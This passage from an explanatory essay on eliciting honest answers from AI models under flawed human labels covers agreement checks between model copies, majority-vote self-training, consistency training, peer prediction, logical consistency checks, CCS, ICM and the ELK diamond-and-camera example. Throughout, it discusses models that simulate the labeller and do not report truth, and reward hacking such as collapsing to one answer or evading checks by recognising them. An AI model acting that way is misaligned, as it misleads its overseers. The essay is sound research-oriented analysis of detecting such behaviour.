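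When copies disagree, developers can send the question to a person, drop it from the training set, or penalise the copies for disagreeing. Sending it to a person focuses the engineer's limited time on the doubtful functions. A penalty changes the reward directly, so it can teach a model to agree with its copies whether or not the answer is right.

### An invented example

Suppose developers ask copies of a model what is wrong with each of 100,000 functions, allowing "nothing" as an answer. They compare two copies' answers for every function and subtract 2 bits for each disagreement. The figures are invented.

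| How the copies answer | Agreement | Disagreements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 95% | 5,000 | 10,000 bits |
| Making up a fault independently | 20% | 80,000 | 160,000 bits |
| Predicting the same engineer | 97% | 3,000 | 6,000 bits |
| Always "nothing" | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |

Honest copies sometimes disagree because one of them misses a bug. Copies that each pick one of five plausible faults at random agree a fifth of the time. Copies that simulate the labeller agree most often of the three kinds, because it is easier to predict that the engineer will approve a tidy function than to find the subtle bug in it.

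The check penalizes invention heavily, but the simulators lose 4,000 bits less than the honest copies. If the labels already gave the simulator a 13,300-bit advantage, as in the first worked example, the honesty gap grows to 17,300 bits. Doubling the penalty would increase it to 21,300.

The check would shrink the gap if the truth were easier to work out than the engineer's opinion. If the honest copies agreed 98% of the time, they would lose only 4,000 bits, and the gap would shrink by 2,000 bits. That level of agreement is plausible for easy questions, but the engineer is usually right about those anyway.

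### Differences that would separate the two policies

To catch a labeller simulator, the copies must differ in something that changes the labeller's opinion but not the correct answer, such as who trained them. Suppose one copy learns from the firm's engineers, who would approve the leap-year function, and another learns from astronomers, who would reject it. Two simulators would disagree about February 2100, while two honest copies would agree. The developers don't need to know in advance which group is right about calendars, only to choose groups that miss different errors. Both groups might still miss the same security hole, and a copy that had learned to predict what people in general accept would also be hard to catch this way.

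Developers can also vary what they tell the copies about the labeller. They might tell one copy that the engineer tested the paging function on 7 and 23 results, and another that the engineer tested it on 20. The function is the same in both cases, so an honest copy gives the same answer. A simulator answers "correct" in the first case and "incorrect" in the second, because only the test on 20 results exposes the bug.

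The Alignment Research Center considered a related idea in its prize contest, where a "reporter" answers questions about what a separate predictor knows. A reporter that simulates people depends little on any particular predictor, so some entrants proposed penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The centre's counterexample was a reporter that first tests whether its predictor behaves as expected, and acts inconsistently if it doesn't. Two entries went further and penalised reporters that would be easy to adapt to other predictors, but a reporter with an obfuscated version of the same test would avoid that penalty too. A simulator in code review could do something similar by recognising when a prompt about the engineer's tests is part of a check.

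### How independent are separately trained models?

Comparing answers from different companies' models would be useful if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

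Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake, and such cases make up a larger fraction of a more accurate model's recorded mistakes.

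Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They started from an existing formula that corrects for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would overlap on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually overlap on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. Across 130 models, they found that similarity between models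 from different developers rose with accuracy. In their tests, models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

Correlated mistakes limit how much extra witnesses can add. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) draws on a result from survey statistics about how many independent estimates n correlated ones are worth. If ρ is the correlation between their errors:

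effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand models are worth less than two.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

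Other evidence is more favourable to asking different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among several models to choose between 12 answers written by one large Qwen model. This method scored 56.7% on one benchmark, compared with 36.7% for taking Qwen's most common answer. On a benchmark that was already nearly solved, the scores were 97.2% and 96.7%. The paper attributes the advantage to errors being less correlated across models than within one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also treats weakly correlated errors as the main factor, and reports that weighting models by how they have agreed in the past may be enough to benefit from them.

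Agreement on open-ended questions is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for that. Developers would therefore need to know how much agreement the question itself produces before treating agreement as evidence.

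None of these studies separates honest mistakes from simulation, but both kinds of agreement probably share a cause. Models learn from much the same human writing, so simulators from two companies could both predict that people will approve the leap-year function.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some researchers have gone further and used agreement in place of labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems this way. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the most common final answer to a problem became its label. Solutions with that answer earned 1 point and the others earned 0. The team used these scores to update the model, then repeated the process.

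At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its best the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. But on a hard set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward when the reward is for matching the majority, as always answering "nothing" does in the invented example.

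The team found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. Developers can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. They can also take the majority labels from the original model rather than the one being trained, so that the answers and the labels can't drift together. This made training much more stable, but the labels keep the original model's mistakes.

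*JURY-RL* (2026) explains why a growing majority is hard to reverse under GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If v is the share of answers in the majority, the scores are:

score for agreeing = √((1 − v) / v)

score for dissenting = −√(v / (1 − v))

When half of 32 copies give the leading answer, those copies each score 1 and the others each score −1. When 31 give it, they each score about 0.18 and the dissenter scores about −5.6. If the dissenter is the copy that remembered the rule about century years, training pushes strongly against its answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers, in which an early lead can lock in.

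Such rewards can be accurate on average even when every point goes to a wrong answer. Suppose 4 of 32 copies give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right one, and the other 26 give assorted wrong answers. The 4 matching copies earn all the points, but 81% of the rewards are still correct because the 26 rightly earn nothing. In an audit of a small Qwen model on maths problems, *TRUER* (2026) found that points for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors late in training.

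Researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some gains may come from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from rewards that have little to do with correctness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes further safeguards, such as requiring agreement across related questions and taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, but adds that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

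That dependence matters more for honesty than for maths. No person judged the solutions in these experiments, so the model could not earn reward by pleasing a judge. If developers start with a model that has already learned to predict the engineer's judgement, most of its copies will approve the leap-year function, and rewarding the majority answer will reinforce that approval.

### Keeping answers the same when opinions change

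Consistency training requires a model's answers to match only between prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as a user's opinion. Developers record the model's answer to a plain question, then add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option and train the model to give its recorded answer anyway. The aim is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user believes.

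Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried this on five of Google's models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They measured how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user had suggested, and how accurately it answered the same general-knowledge test without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion, before and after | Accuracy without suggestions, before and after |
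|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% to 61.7% | 61.0% to 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% to 80.0% | 76.9% to 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% to 74.0% | 65.9% to 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% to 79.5% | 81.4% to 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% to 89.2% | 90.3% to 89.1% |

Another version, which trained the model to have matching internal activity on the two prompts, reduced sycophancy about as well. Using the model's own recorded answers mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy without suggestions fell to 66.4% when the team trained it on answers from the older, weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

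This training stops the labeller simulator from using whatever the prompt reveals about the labeller's opinion. It would help with the two prompts about the engineer's tests if the recorded answer was honest. But a simulator that learned the engineer's habits from thousands of labels predicts that the engineer will approve tidy code, and gives that answer to the plain question too. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe.

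They also warn that a model might learn to ignore evidence along with opinions. "I think this function is fine" is only an opinion, but an honest model should change its answer when it reads evidence such as "this function lost a customer's last search result."

### Paying for answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method that economists and computer scientists developed for paying people whose reports nobody can check, rewards an answer for the information it gives about other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model, called the source, answers a question. Another model, the target, answers it separately. A third model, the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's:

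score for the source = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives a 10% probability to the target's answer, which describes the paging bug, and raises it to 80% after reading the source's account of the same bug. The source then earns 3 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A source that invents an unrelated fault leaves the estimate at 10% or lowers it, so it earns nothing or loses bits. If every copy always answers "nothing", the strategy that ruined majority voting, the expert can predict the answers without help, so peer prediction gives no reward.

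The score also favours better-informed answers. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a good explanation of the paging bug might help the expert predict even the answers of copies that missed it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. This means that no participant can expect to gain by switching to deception while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also show that this remains approximately true when participants' starting beliefs differ, provided the pool is large and varied.

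In the main training experiment, the researchers first lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction, with a 135-million-parameter model as the expert, to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge score the answers directly.

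In further tests with honest and deceptive copies of the same model, peer prediction distinguished the two better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They saw a similar pattern with one of Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained models, which is closer to the engineer's case than a model instructed to lie.

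The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. People share many misconceptions about general knowledge, which may explain the negative correlation, but the study doesn't establish this.

The proof of honesty covers only a participant who deviates alone, but copies of a single model are likely to change together. It also assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. A language model also has information about the labeller, which can be easier for copies to agree on than the truth. If "correct" and "incorrect" are equally common verdicts, honest copies that agree 95% of the time would earn an average of about 0.71 bits each from a well-calibrated expert, while copies that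 simulate the labeller and agree 97% of the time would earn about 0.81.

A single simulator among honest copies would still earn less than they do on the functions where the engineer is wrong, because its verdict would mislead the expert about their verdicts. A single honest copy among simulators would earn less than they do for the same reason. Peer prediction would therefore tend to preserve whichever policy most copies already follow.

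Qiu and colleagues' tests with different numbers of deceivers partly support this. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a lone deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. In the training experiment that restored Llama's accuracy, three of the four copies were not instructed to deceive.

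## Checking answers to different questions against each other

Copies of a model can all give the same wrong verdict on the leap-year function, so developers can also compare a model's answers to different questions. One answer often limits what the others can be. For example, a model that approves the paging function shouldn't also report that a search with 20 results shows only 19 of them.

### Penalising improbable patterns

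A commenter on Cotra's report wanted developers to judge all of a model's answers together, and gave the example of a hundred claims that are each 70% likely. The same idea works for code review if the engineer's beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose the engineer gives each of 100 functions an 80% chance of being correct and treats them as unrelated. Twenty of the functions are broken, and the model can identify them.

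If training scores each verdict by the logarithm of the probability the engineer assigns to it, a verdict of "correct" loses about 0.3 bits and "incorrect" loses about 2.3 bits. The total penalty is 32 bits for approving all 100 functions and 72 bits for giving the honest verdicts.

Under the commenter's scheme, developers drop this score and look for suspicious patterns, such as too few rejections. If the engineer's probabilities are right, the number of broken functions will be between 12 and 28 about 97% of the time, and the chance that none is broken is about 1 in 5 billion. A model that approves everything therefore gets a heavy penalty, and the honest model gets none. If the engineer's confidence varies, developers can run the same test at each confidence level. For instance, the model should approve about 90% of the functions that the engineer rates at 90%.

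Developers can't penalise every improbable set of answers, because the true set is improbable too. Under the engineer's beliefs, any particular list of 20 rejections and 80 approvals has a probability of about 1 in 2⁷². The commenter therefore limited the penalties to patterns that are simple to describe, such as "approves everything" or "rejects every fifth function". If developers write down a thousand patterns, each with a probability below one in a million under the engineer's beliefs, the true answers would match one of them at most once in a thousand batches.

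Honest answers lose almost no reward under this scheme, but a model that rejects 20 functions at random would usually pass the same tests. Training therefore also needs a signal that rewards true answers more than random guesses, such as reliable labels on easier questions.

The scheme fails badly when the labeller is biased. Suppose the labeller is an engineer who is 99% sure that each of 50 functions is correct, but all 50 wrongly give February 2100 a 29th day. The honest model rejects all 50. Rejecting every function that handles February 2100 is a simple pattern, and it has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ under the engineer's beliefs, so the honest model gets the heaviest penalty for exposing the engineer's misconception.

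The engineer went wrong partly by treating the 50 verdicts as unrelated. If the engineer had allowed a 2% chance of being mistaken about the leap-year rule, the pattern would have had a probability of about 2%, and a test with a one-in-a-million threshold would not have flagged the honest model. But people rarely allow for error in beliefs they have never questioned.

### Catching contradictions

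Logical checks don't need the labeller's probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of any set of outcomes when exactly one of them will happen. If A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

Such checks can expose a labeller simulator when the labeller's opinions conflict. The engineer reviews the paging function and answers "correct". If asked how many of 20 results it shows, the engineer runs it and answers "19". A simulator that predicts both answers contradicts itself, so developers can penalise it.

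To avoid the penalty, the simulator must change one of its answers. It can report the bug, which is the honest answer. If it instead answers that the function shows all 20 results, it contradicts a label that the engineer got right and loses about 6.6 bits, the same amount it would lose by answering the other question honestly. With a penalty of at least 6.6 bits for each contradiction, the simulator can't increase its reward by repeating the engineer's mistake.

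If developers found an easy companion question like this for 1,200 of the 2,000 predictable errors in the first worked example, the honesty gap would fall from 13,300 bits to about 5,300. Developers don't know which labels are wrong, so they would have to write companion questions for all 100,000 functions. An honest model would also lose some reward for its own occasional contradictions. The leap-year functions would stay among the remaining 800 errors, because the engineer says February 2100 has 29 days however the question is worded.

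*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers nobody can verify. Each rule specifies how the true answers to related questions must relate to each other. If a model's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, gives inconsistent answers. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns makes no difference to the game (if castling is impossible), yet it sometimes changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.6% of 200,000 test positions. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail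 but granted it when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record.

Fluri and colleagues found that reducing one kind of contradiction in GPT-4's forecasts did not make the model more consistent in general. The language models they tested are now old, but this result still matters for training. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. The share of pairs whose probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. However, large disagreements between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, did not change significantly.

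### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, and pay out only one dollar. For a statement with probability a and its negation with probability b, their measure is:

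inconsistency = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The result is 0 when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 50% and 60% but about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty, much as the logarithmic loss does.

The team ran ten such checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score (lower is better). A positive correlation in the table means the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

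| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Statement and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" against A and B separately | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check, the simplest, predicted it on only one. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets.

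Consistency and accuracy are correlated across models, but making one model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by adjusting its forecasts on related questions to make them consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check and several others, and the team warned that a model could learn to exploit a reward for consistency in the same way.

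The reverse may work better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters was 15% less inconsistent by the gambler's measure after it learned forecasting through reinforcement learning, although its consistency on negation got worse.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy. They began with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, and generated related questions for each forecast. Replacing its forecasts with the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without further training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse.

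For their own method, they trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Averaging ten forecasts of the same event, with no other change, improved it by 6.6%. They also trained the smaller model on how past events had turned out, and developers have no equivalent data for code whose bugs nobody has found.

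Researchers have started to make consistency a direct training target. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) proposes a reward based on guaranteed betting losses, which can be calculated without information about outcomes. But supervised training may be a poor way to teach consistency. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models trained on examples of consistent reasoning generalised poorly to new scenarios, and the researchers switched to reinforcement learning.

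### Looking for a consistent signal inside the model

All these checks apply to what a model writes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied one to a model's internal activity, hoping to find the model's knowledge even when its answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels.

For the paging function, developers would write two texts, one ending "This function is correct" and the other "This function is incorrect". The model reads both, and the developers record its internal activity as two long lists of numbers. They subtract the average for all the "correct" texts from the first list, and the average for all the "incorrect" texts from the second, so that the final word matters less. They then train a simple detector to turn each list into a probability that the text is true. If p₁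 is the probability for "correct" and p₂ for "incorrect", the loss is:

loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A detector that always answered 50% would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. The loss is 0.25 at 50% and 50%, and 0.01 at 90% and 10%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the team reported whichever reading was more accurate.

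Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, covering tasks such as film reviews and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after adjusting for a bias towards one option) and 83.7% for a detector trained on correct labels.

They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Developers would want this behaviour in the engineer's case, although the evidence for it here comes from a single model.

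The argument for CCS was that few features of a model's internal activity besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a detector can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a detector could give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when a function's name begins with a vowel, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every function, even though the detector had learned nothing about bugs.

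The proof shows that such detectors exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, the team randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance (50% accuracy) at identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS detectors had instead learned to separate the two words perfectly.

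A more realistic experiment added the opinion of an expert called Alice, again at random. The detectors predicted Alice's opinion instead of judging the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her opinion of the text. Almost half of the CCS detectors gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. The other methods were less affected.

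Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the detectors might not track anything like Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, for instance, they might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The results are still a bad sign for code review, where the engineer's opinion would be as useful to a model as Alice's.

One response is to remove the distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs of texts into clusters with similar internal activity and subtracts each cluster's averages. If the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews form separate clusters, this removes most of the difference between them. But the method doesn't help the detector identify which remaining feature is the model's own belief.

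### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled examples and a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but not from human feedback. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them.

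The score for a set of labels has two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the method takes one label away, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms. The other part is the number of logical contradictions between labels:

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

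The constant α sets the balance and usually starts at 50. Mutual predictability is high when all the labels follow a single idea that the model understands. For example, if most labels mark functions with bugs as "incorrect", the model can work out the rule and predict the rest. But the labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same. Checking for contradictions prevents this, because two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and "A is better than B" can't have the same label as "B is better than A".

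Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
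4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with probability e^(ΔU/T), where ΔU is the change in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. With the team's settings, it keeps a change that lowers the score by 10 about 37% of the time at first, but only about 0.04% after a thousand steps. The search needed two to four steps per example on average. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them.

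The table compares Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on reference labels, and with CCS detectors. The tasks were to check solutions to school maths problems, to recognise common misconceptions, and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The reference labels were correct for the first two tasks. For the third, one person labelled each example.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
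|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the work with files that contained no labels, and one researcher replicated the findings on another model with separate code. They couldn't rule out that the benchmarks had appeared in Llama's training data, but the untrained models scored close to chance on them.

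The result on misconceptions is the most relevant to honesty. A model that labelled each claim by how many people believe it would do badly on questions about broken mirrors, so the idea ICM found was closer to the truth than to popular belief. But people had already corrected all these misconceptions, probably in text the model had read. The model had probably read the leap-year rule too, but it could not have read about a bug that no one has described.

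In another test, the model read two blog posts and decided which was more likely to have a male author. Five people who tried this were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, about the same as training on the correct answers. The people's labels contained no contradictions, so they would have passed a logical check. Because ICM did not use those labels, it gave the model no reward for learning the people's mistakes.

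Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Showing the model thousands of long examples at once was impractical, so they divided 5,000 pairs of replies into groups. They trained a model on all but one group, had it relabel the group it hadn't seen, and repeated this for each group. Where labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident about. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

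On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another model's reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the answers, so the comparison measures how highly that grader rated them. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels but more accurate than one trained on 512.

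ICM did no better than guessing on one task, which the team had designed to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. "Prefers poems about the sun" is a coherent rule, and a model given that rule could easily predict one label from the others. But nothing in the examples points to the rule, and it is unrelated to how the model already judges poems. ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model.

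Further tests suggest that predictability matters more than the logical constraints. Without them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. The search may not be essential either. Canavan and colleagues, whose stress tests found that unsupervised methods often follow whatever feature stands out most, report that a procedure that takes much less compute produces labels of similar accuracy. The model labels the examples, is shown some of those labels, and then relabels the examples several times.

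The team also compared ICM's labels with correct labels to which they had added random errors until the accuracy matched. Models learned better from ICM's labels, and the researchers suspected this was because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. That helps if the understanding is right, but it also suggests that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, in which case a model trained on its labels would learn the mistakes too.

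### Coherent and false

Many different sets of answers are usually free of contradictions. For example, there are about a million ways to label twenty unrelated statements and their negations as true or false without a contradiction, and only one of them is entirely correct. Logical connections between the statements rule out many of the incorrect labelings, but not a false account of the world that is consistent with itself.

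The engineer's calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, is wrong but has no internal contradictions. Europe used such a calendar, the Julian calendar, for centuries. A model that followed it could answer thousands of questions about the length of months and the number of days between dates, and pass every check on negation, addition and order. Mutual predictability might even favour it, because its leap-year rule is simpler than the true one and makes each label easier to predict from the others.

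Some theory supports this possibility. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses methods like ICM as favouring policies with short descriptions, and a false rule can be shorter than a true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that language models repeat common human falsehoods, as one would expect if their training objective has no built-in preference for truth.

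Farquhar and colleagues expected methods after CCS to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and such beliefs are fairly consistent. Many of these sets of beliefs would therefore pass additional logical tests, as the model's own knowledge would. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses this problem, and their results are far better than those of CCS. But "what a competent engineer would approve" is also a single idea that a model can understand, and labels based on it would predict one another well.

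Real people are less consistent than the Julian calendar, which can help developers catch a simulator of a person in a contradiction. After reading the official rule, the engineer might agree that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and that 2100 is not a leap year. A simulator that predicts both answers but also approves the function has contradicted itself. It could avoid this by predicting what the engineer would conclude after noticing the conflict. If the engineer would give up the old belief, the simulator's answer becomes the true one. If the engineer would decide that the official rule must be a misprint, the simulator can also reject the rule, and its answers will be consistent again.

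## Regularisation that favours the honest policy

A simulator with consistent answers can look exactly like an honest model from the outside, but it arrives at those answers differently. Regularisation tries to exploit that difference with an extra term in the training objective, such as a penalty on how complicated the model is or how long it takes to answer:

total penalty = loss on the labels + λ × regulariser

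The developers choose λ, the weight on the extra term. Suppose the simulator scores 90 on some measure of complexity and the honest policy scores 50. If the labels are perfect, the two policies tie on the first term, so any λ above zero favours the honest one. If the developers train on the 30,000 most certain labels from the earlier example, the honest policy is 160 bits behind on the first term, so λ must be above 4 for the 40-point difference in complexity to outweigh that gap.

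A very large λ would cause a different problem. A model that gives every function the same 80% chance of being correct might have a complexity of only 2 and a loss on the labels 20,000 bits higher than the simulator's. It would beat the honest policy if λ were above about 413.

This depends on the invented scores of 50 and 90. If they were swapped, the same term would favour the simulator. Most of the theoretical work has therefore looked for a measure on which honest policies reliably score lower.

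### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a measure using a thought experiment in which an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show, given its current view and a possible sequence of actions. People can't understand the plans themselves, so they judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. A video of the diamond on its pedestal might come from a plan that stops a thief, or from one in which the thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera.

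The predictor has to take any tampering with the camera into account to predict what it will show afterwards. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on break-ins simple enough for people to judge correctly from the video.

The honest reporter, or direct translator, finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and puts them into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Both give perfect answers in training, but their answers differ when a plan makes the camera show something false.

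For each proposed penalty, the team tried to describe a predictor for which training would still produce the simulator. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a single coherent example counted against a penalty, however unlikely. A penalty with a counterexample might still work on the models developers build.

### Penalising complexity

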